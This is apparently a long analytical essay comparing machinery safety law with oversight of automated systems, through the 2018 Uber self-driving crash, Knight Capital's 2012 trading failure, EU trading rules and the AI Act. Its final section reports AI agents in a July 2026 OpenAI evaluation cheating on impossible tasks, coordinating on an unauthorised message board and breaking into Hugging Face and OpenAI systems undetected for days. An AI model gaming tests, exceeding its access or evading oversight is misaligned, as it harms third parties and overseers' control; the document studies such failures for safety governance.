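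These figures cover one person on one trip, so they don't give a general rate of inattention, but they show how much worse supervision can be on the road than in a laboratory. Unlike most participants in the robot experiments, Vasquez had no warning that a fault was coming. She also couldn't use her hands and feet to respond to a hazard while she was looking elsewhere.

Uber had recently made the driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to the driver, with a tablet to simplify the logging. This let it run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019). Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the job was for its drivers.

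A second operator would have helped, but only to a limited extent. If two people each looked away 34 per cent of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12 per cent of the time. In practice they might distract each other, or a colleague's presence might discourage them from watching television. The NTSB thought the second operator was valuable partly as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

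The same difficulty faces anyone who supervises an AI system with a kill switch at hand, including the human overseers required by the EU AI Act. Testing the switch doesn't address this difficulty. The investigators found no defect in the Volvo's brakes, and a brake test hours before the crash would have shown that the car could stop.

### What the machinery order would have required

A machine designer would have begun with the car and its software. The first step covers control systems, so the designer would have made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed and allow for pedestrians who cross between junctions. The designer would also have lowered the car's speed. Uber could have kept the car off public roads until the software could deal with pedestrians like Herzberg.

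The second step, safeguarding, includes automatic emergency braking. Uber had two systems that could have provided it, Volvo's and its own. It disabled Volvo's and suppressed its own in the situations where braking mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing its full capabilities. In machinery terms, Uber had used the person at the brake as a substitute for safeguarding.

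Uber might reply that these measures were beyond the state of the art, since the two radars interfered with each other and the software was still under development. Its own changes after the crash weaken that defence. Uber stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018, with changes at every level:

- It limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h in Tempe. At the lower speed, a car has less than a third of the kinetic energy.
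- It changed the software to keep tracking history and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.
- It moved its own radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, and left Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on.
- It removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking even when this would only soften a collision.
- It put two operators back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds.
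- It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and set up a separate safety department.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to avoid her. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations. But it suggests that the first-step measures were feasible a few months after the crash.

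Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but this is reassuring only for the speeds at which it was then testing. It does not show whether the car could have done without the delay at 72 km/h. Under the machinery order, that uncertainty would have been a reason to drive more slowly until someone found out.

### Whether the driver was to blame

Vasquez broke a clear rule, and it is fair to ask how much the design contributed. Uber prohibited phones and could dismiss operators for using them. She had completed at least three weeks of training. Records from the video service show that her account was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not.

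An attentive driver would probably have had time to act. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone in the driver's place could reasonably have responded instantly. The NTSB estimates that she had 2 to 4 seconds, longer than most people needed in the robot experiments. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving at 8 km/h could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That was easier than spotting a stranger at full speed, but the NTSB's estimate looks cautious. At the latest braking point it allows, the car was nearly 40 metres from Herzberg and needed only about 21 to stop.

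Prosecutors held Vasquez responsible. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023 (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years' supervised probation and left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

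The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers disputed what she had been looking at, saying the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because leaving her alone in the car would eventually cause a crash.

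The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Visual Expert objects that this finding focuses on Vasquez even though the Board itself explained why people in her position stop paying attention. The objection has some merit, since the Board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

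But the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). On this view, the arrangement can be unsafe even if Vasquez was at fault.

The machinery order supports Sumwalt, because applying it means considering what protection is left when someone fails to do their job. HSE rejects the padlocked gate for the same reason. Uber had direct evidence that its operators did not always follow the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its supervisors looked at camera footage only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Vasquez was not one of them, and investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her footage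 before the crash.

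## Knight Capital's runaway trading software, 2012, and the rules on trading algorithms

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that was making share trades that nobody had requested, whereas Vasquez had only a few seconds to stop the car. Senior staff noticed something odd as the market opened, but the firm still lost more than $460 million.

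The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in the order that settled its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The faulty program, a router called SMARS, took a customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. For example, it might fill an order for 5,000 shares through fifty child orders of 100 shares each.

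### Old code on the eighth server

The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

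In July 2012 Knight prepared new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages but missed one. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

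Power Peg was a hazard with no remaining use, so Knight could have removed it years earlier without giving anything up. The designer of a robot cell, who has to trade safety against speed, rarely has such an easy first step. But Knight did intend to delete the code in 2012, and a single slip left it on one machine, which is a good reason to want a second step as well.

### The attempt to stop it

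The first signs of the problem were 97 e-mails that one of Knight's internal systems sent to a group of staff from about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began. The e-mails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders with Power Peg and began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router.

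Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account also collected positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from. Their monitoring tool made this harder because it lagged when trading was heavy, gave inaccurate reports that morning, and did not display the limits on positions.

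Knight then relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, a natural thing to try when a system fails on the day of a change. But the new code had kept Power Peg from running, so further incoming orders activated Power Peg on those seven servers too.

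By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had carried out 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. The trades also moved market prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

A worker can press a red button without knowing why the robot arm is moving, because the button halts everything nearby. Stopping only the faulty part requires finding it first, and Knight's staff did not know which part it was. Halting everything would have interrupted a large share of the country's stock trading. The SEC does not explain why nobody disconnected the router sooner, but the model of Helander and colleagues would predict hesitation when a false alarm is this disruptive.

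The episode lends some support to the case for a better stop button. With a single switch and an instruction to use it whenever unexplained positions appeared, Knight might have cut the router off within a few minutes. The SEC also concluded that technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Even a prompt halt would not have undone the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The loss came from these unwanted positions, which remained after the router stopped.

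### The loss per minute

The stopping-delay formula from the robot cell gives a rough idea of what a faster halt would have been worth. If the loss built up evenly, then:

$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million per minute

A limit that tripped after one minute would have held the loss to about $10.2 million and avoided the other $450 million, or 98 per cent of the total.

Knight even had a suitable limit on paper, a maximum position of $2 million for the account in question, counting purchases and sales together. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million per second on average. If they had built up in that account at this rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

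| What halts the orders | Delay | Loss at an even rate |
|---|---|---|
| The $2 million limit, if it had blocked orders | 0.8 s | $0.14 million |
| A limit that trips after one minute | 1 min | $10.2 million |
| A person who disconnects the router after five minutes | 5 min | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 min | $460 million |

Knight probably lost money faster as time went on, rather than at the assumed even rate. Power Peg ran on one server at first and on more later, and large purchases push prices up, so each further batch tends to cost more than the last. If the position and the cost of each share both grew steadily, the loss would rise with the square of the time. The first minute would then have cost only about $230,000, which is $460 million divided by 45 squared. In that case, an early limit would have prevented even more of the loss, and a person who took five minutes to stop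 the trading would have kept the loss under $6 million. The figures in the table are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

### What the SEC faulted

The SEC brought its case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. Among other things, the rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an abnormal price or size. Because these orders must be stopped before they enter the market, a system that only reports a breach after the trade cannot satisfy the requirement.

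Knight had placed most of its controls against erroneous orders in the systems that handled orders before they reached the router, but the fault arose in the router itself. One control, a cap on how far a price could stray from the market, did carry over to the router's child orders. It did not apply to orders received before the opening and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of that kind.

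The $2 million limit failed for a different reason. Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, so orders could still go out after the firm exceeded it.

Knight would struggle to argue that automatic limits were beyond the state of the art, because one of its trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

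The SEC's remaining findings were that Knight had no written rules for installing code on the router, no supervisory procedures for handling a serious incident, and inadequate reviews of its controls. The SEC said a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It did not find that staff lacked the technical means to disconnect the router.

The SEC's emphasis on missing limits is weaker evidence for limits than it may seem, because the agency was enforcing a rule about preventing bad orders and would have focused on limits whatever else had gone wrong. The arithmetic is more independent evidence, since it depends only on how fast the router traded and how long people needed to intervene.

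Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about as much as it had lost, on average, every 70 seconds of the runaway trading. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight's shares had lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press report *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and by the time of the penalty it had merged with Getco, a rival that had helped to rescue it.

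### Limits and a kill function in European law

The European Union requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have both automatic limits and a means of halting their orders. These rules are set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) and have applied since January 2018.

Article 15 requires controls that act before an order reaches the market:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside a set price range;
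- maximum values and volumes for orders;
- a maximum number of messages to an exchange;
- execution throttles, which count how often a strategy has run and automatically disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff re-enables it.

The throttle closely resembles a protective stop, and it is the control on this list most likely to have caught Power Peg. Knight's 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of each order might never have tripped.

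Article 12 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their "unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, on any exchange they use. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. That ability would have spared Knight's staff much of their search.

The kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades, so it would not have removed the positions Knight had already built up. Cancelling orders also does not necessarily stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones. Article 14 therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market, managing the remaining positions, and deciding when to use the kill function. Firms must review and test these arrangements every year.

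Monitoring comes between the limits and the kill function. Under Article 16, a trader and an independent risk-control function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

### Whether the rules rank them

The Regulation does not rank Article 15 above Article 12. It has no equivalent of the machinery rule that an emergency stop may not replace other safeguards, and no requirement to exhaust one kind of measure before using the next. The recitals say only that different types of risk call for different types of control, and they group those controls by whether they apply before, during or after trading.

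In practice, requiring both has much the same effect as a ban on substitution. A firm with an excellent kill function but no price collars is breaking the law, just like a manufacturer that fits a stop button but no guard. But machinery law also sets a priority for any further spending once a firm has met both requirements, which the trading rules do not.

The parent law, Directive 2014/65/EU, contains a hint that limits rank above a kill function. It requires trading systems to have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and to prevent erroneous orders, but the same provision does not mention a kill function. Legislators left that to the technical rules beneath the directive.

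But the trading rules differ from machinery law in which control may be left out. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the Union's financial markets regulator, accepts in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm may omit one of the Article 15 controls if that control is not relevant to the firm's trading or if another control achieves the same goal, provided the firm justifies this in its annual self-assessment. Article 12 contains no such exception for the kill function, whereas machinery law sometimes lets a manufacturer leave out the emergency stop. On balance, the trading rules require both controls and do not rank them. They support machinery law's ranking of safer design above emergency stops only in the weaker sense that a means of stopping is never enough by itself.

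Later amendments have not changed this. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU* (2022) rewrote the parent provision to include newer EU rules on digital resilience, but kept the wording on limits and erroneous orders. As of December 2024, a legal database listed no amendments to the European Commission's Regulation itself, and ESMA still relied on Articles 15 and 16 and on the kill function in its February 2026 briefing.

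### Hard limits as guards for software

A hard limit on software checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that exceeds a set bound. It is the closest software equivalent to a guard on a machine, because it works whether or not anyone is watching and whatever caused the bad action. ESMA's briefing is not binding, but it explains what supervisors expect. It distinguishes these mandatory "hard blocks", which traders may not override on their own, from "soft blocks", which are warnings that traders may dismiss.

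ESMA also wants firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop, as Power Peg was, cannot exceed the parent order by sending many small ones.

ESMA's advice to write hard blocks into the algorithm itself where possible is more debatable. Power Peg once depended on a counter within the same router, and Knight accidentally disabled that protection while reorganising the code. The SEC prefers to place the limits immediately before orders leave for the market. This seems safer, because changing the algorithm does not remove a check outside it. The hard mechanical stop on a robot's axis works independently of the robot's program for the same reason.

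Pre-trade limits also fail. ESMA reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, and found that practices were "not always robust", although the rules had applied for six years. A limit can be high enough to let through a lot of damage, or low enough that people look for ways around it, so it makes sense to keep the kill function even where the limits are good.

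Some firms now use AI, including generative AI, to produce the signals their trading algorithms act on, often with no human in between. In response, ESMA has firms take those signals into account when they set their limits. A price collar blocks a bad order whether it came from a simple formula or a neural network that nobody can fully explain, so a firm can limit what such a network does without understanding how it works.

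Trading is unusually well suited to this approach because every order has a price and a size, and a firm can route all its orders through one checkpoint before they reach the exchange. An AI system that writes code or sends messages has no such checkpoint unless its developer builds one. The developer also has to decide what to count, since a harmful message may be no larger than a harmless one.

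## The EU AI Act: risk reduction by design and the stop button

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), follows the machinery order more closely than the trading rules do. It places most of its safety requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, which are either safety components of regulated products such as medical devices or systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring, policing or running a water supply. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

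The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no court has yet had to decide how far a provider may rely on a stop button.

### The same three steps

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The table compares Article 9(5) with the order of priority in machinery law. The text of Article 9(5) is from the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

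| | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.2(b) | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate hazards or, if that is not possible, minimise risks | Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible |
| Control | Take the necessary protective measures against risks that design cannot eliminate | Where appropriate, take mitigation and control measures against risks that the provider cannot eliminate |
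| Information | Tell users about residual risks, training and protective equipment | Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training |
| Order | "In the order given" | No express order |

Suppose a water company buys an AI system that sets the chlorine dose for a town. A malfunction could endanger health, so the system would probably count as high-risk. Under Article 9(5), the provider would first look for a safer design, such as a cap on the dose the system can order. A separate sensor that closes the chlorine valve would be a control measure against the remaining risk. The provider would also have to explain the system's limits to the company and, where appropriate, train its staff.

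The absence of the words "in the order given" from Article 9(5) may matter. The EU's 2017 medical devices law contains almost the same three steps, but requires manufacturers to follow them in order of priority. Legislators had a model with an explicit ranking and wrote the AI Act without one. Some ranking is still implicit in the steps, because the control measures are for risks that the provider "cannot" eliminate.

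### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people who oversee a high-risk system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, to interpret its output and disregard, override or reverse it, and to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

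The Act does not define a safe state, and for many systems cutting the power would not produce one. If staff switch off the chlorine system, the valve might stay at a dangerous setting, or the town might receive untreated water. A better procedure would set the valve to a fixed, conservative dose and hand control to an operator. The provider has to work this out in advance, so even the stop depends on design work. Machinery law similarly requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks.

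Stopping is also less useful against some of the harms the Act covers. Article 14 protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. If a hiring system has been rejecting qualified women for a month, a stop button prevents further rejections but doesn't help the women already rejected. The power to reverse the system's output would help them more.

The Act does not clearly require a stop button on every high-risk system. The provider must enable people either to intervene or to interrupt the system, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 14(3) lets the provider choose between building oversight measures into the system and specifying measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could therefore argue that a particular system needs no stop, much as a machinery manufacturer may omit an emergency stop that would not reduce the risk.

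The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness probably does little to prevent it, judging by the case of the trained operator in Tempe.

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is closer to a hold-to-run control than to an emergency stop, because the deployer can't proceed unless people act. The two-person rule does not apply where Union or national law considers it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

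### Whether a stop may replace safer design

Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act, read together, lead to much the same result as the machinery rule that an emergency stop is a backup and "not a substitute" for other safeguards. The result is less secure, though, because Article 14 does not state the rule.

A high-risk system has to meet both articles. If a provider could feasibly have reduced a risk through design and did not, it has breached Article 9(5)(a), however good its stop button is. Article 14(2) also directs human oversight "in particular" at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 9. The Commission describes the emergency stop on a machine in nearly the same way.

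Suppose, using invented figures, that without safeguards the chlorine system would order an unsafe dose 40 times in ten years, and that the provider considers four acceptable. If staff press the stop in time in nine cases out of ten, four unsafe doses get through and the provider meets its target. A cap on the dose would let through only two, even with nobody watching. The cap is technically feasible, so Article 9(5)(a) does not allow the provider to leave it out merely because the button already achieves an acceptable result. The provider is also guessing that staff will catch nine out of ten. If they catch only half, 20 unsafe doses get through.

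A provider could object that a stop button is itself part of the system's "design and development", especially since Article 14(3) refers to oversight measures built into the system. Machinery law rules out this argument by calling the first step "inherently safe design", a phrase that Article 9 doesn't use. But a court would probably still reject the argument, because if every built-in control counted as design, there would be little left for the separate step on mitigation and control.

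The provider might also rely on Article 9(4), which calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. This argument is not very convincing either, because the balance concerns how to fulfil the requirements, not whether to fulfil them.

The standard of "acceptable" risk gives providers more discretion. An earlier version of Article 9 required them to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible. The final version requires them to do so as far as technically feasible, and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable risk to proportionality and to the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company may stop reducing a risk once further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A provider could then defend a cheap stop button by showing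 that a safer design would be disproportionately expensive.

That defence would excuse some missing design measures, but it would not make the stop button equal to them. The cost of a better measure affects whether it is practicable, as it does for Britain's HSE, but having a stop button does not make that measure any less practicable.

The most serious gap is in Article 9(3), which limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk in these ways, Article 9 arguably does not cover it, and human oversight under Article 14 may be the main protection left. In the same situation, machinery law requires the manufacturer to come as close to the safety objective as the state of the art allows. The difference would matter most for very capable AI systems, whose behaviour developers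 cannot fully predict or control.

### Where the stop button came from

The wording seems to have come from AI ethics rather than machinery standards. An expert group appointed by the Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019 with a checklist for developers. The group asked whether they had provided a stop button or procedure to abort an operation safely where needed, and whether this would abort the process entirely or in part, or hand control to a human.

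The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI gave the example of a stop button in a driverless car, for use when a human decides the car is not operating safely. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a stop button or similar procedure but did not mention a safe state.

The European Parliament added the safe state in 2023, along with an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk or harm the system's performance. The final text leaves out the exception. Algolia's *Article 14*, an undated copy of what appears to be a late draft, includes the stop and the safe state without the exception, and differs only slightly from the final wording.

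This history may explain why the ban on substitution is missing. The expert group was listing what a responsible developer should have, and such a checklist does not need to rank its items. I found no sign in these texts that anyone considered the machinery rule and rejected it. But a provider could still point out that legislators who wanted such a rule could have taken it from existing EU law.

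### Later dates and unfinished standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to systems used in the listed sensitive fields from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 14.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption creates an awkward incentive in a law that puts design first, because a provider can avoid the duties by leaving an old design alone.

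The amendment exempts machinery, but the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law that reflect Articles 9 and 14. These requirements will be in the same annex as the rule on emergency stops. The maker of an AI-controlled press will still be unable to substitute a stop for a guard, even if a hiring-software company could take advantage of the sentence missing from Article 14.

Technical standards could settle some of the doubt about ranking. As with machinery, a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the law once the Union has formally cited that standard. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

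The standards on risk management and human oversight were both still in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. The human-oversight draft opened for public comment in Germany in August, with comments due by 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

Of the two drafts, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (May 2026) is more relevant to the question of ranking. It has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control" and another on applying it. It also takes some definitions from the standard for medical devices, which puts safe design first. If the final text keeps a hierarchy of that kind, providers who want the presumption of conformity will have to follow a ranking that the Act only implies.

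The draft leaves providers considerable freedom in other respects. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify what levels are acceptable. It defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. A provider could therefore argue that it does not yet have to use a promising but unproven way of making AI models safer.

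Critics may have little chance to change the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well, and to deal with the comments in the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make sure the bodies writing these standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

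### General-purpose models

Articles 9 and 14 apply to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) only if someone builds it into a high-risk system. The model itself comes under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025. Article 55 sets the main safety duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that arise from the most advanced models and could spread across the Union. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

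Under Article 55, these providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not rank these duties or require a stop button. The duty to mitigate leaves the choice of measures open, so a provider could try to satisfy it with a kill switch, better training or tighter limits on who may use the model. Article 55 gives providers of the most powerful models no equivalent of the three steps in Article 9(5), although those steps apply to a hiring tool built on one of their models.

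The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Companies may sign it to show how they comply, but unlike a harmonised standard it gives them no presumption of conformity. Its examples of safety measures include filtering training data, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and releasing the model in stages. Companies can choose from or combine these measures, and the Code sets no order of priority among them.

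DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, proposes priorities for one part of the Code, but they concern how a company is organised. That part requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This could at least help a company establish in advance who has the authority to use a kill switch, which Knight Capital had not clearly done.

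The Code does not make shutdown a required safeguard, but it lists loss of control among the systemic risks that signatories must assess, and defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Article 14 treats the ability to stop a system as a protection against risk, whereas the Code treats losing that ability as a risk in itself. A company can hardly rely on its kill switch to address the risk that the switch will stop working, so it would need another measure, such as a model less inclined to resist shutdown or computers the model cannot reach. For this one risk, the Code therefore pushes companies towards earlier safeguards, even though it does not rank safeguards.

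Signatories also commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must take further measures, which may include holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model. Not releasing a dangerous model is like Uber's option of keeping its test car off public roads until the software was ready. The decision is made before any harm occurs, so it doesn't depend on someone reacting in time. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company under commercial pressure may set lenient ones.

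The Commission can impose its own stop by requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It has had the power to enforce the rules on these models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A withdrawal would cut off customers in the Union, but it would not by itself halt copies of the model running inside the company.

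## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company didn't know about the attack for more than a week.

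OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that it cannot rule out that the model misled it. METR's remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies.

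### An impossible test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had left out some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure the most the models could do. METR estimated that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

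Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so came across other agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

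The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They could already work out the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected a scorer to check how they had reached those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

### Who noticed, and what ended the attack

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

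The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but it could not halt them because they were running on OpenAI's computers and it did not yet know whose agents they were. Some agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked and kept running.

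Most of the attacking agents had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. The remaining agents continued the attack, and nearly a day later they were copying Hugging Face's source code.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its internal systems. Its investigators connected the two incidents on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

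### Eight days to detect, five and a half hours to act

The table breaks down the stopping delay. Its times, apart from the lockout, come from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the break-in began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 0 |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Agents share working Hugging Face credentials on the message board | 26 minutes |
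| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run their own commands on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | about 2 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert | 199 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs | 205 hours |

Detection took up 97 per cent of the 205 hours OpenAI took to act. A perfect kill switch pressed at the moment of the alert would have saved only the last five and a half hours. The attack itself had ended sooner, because Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier.

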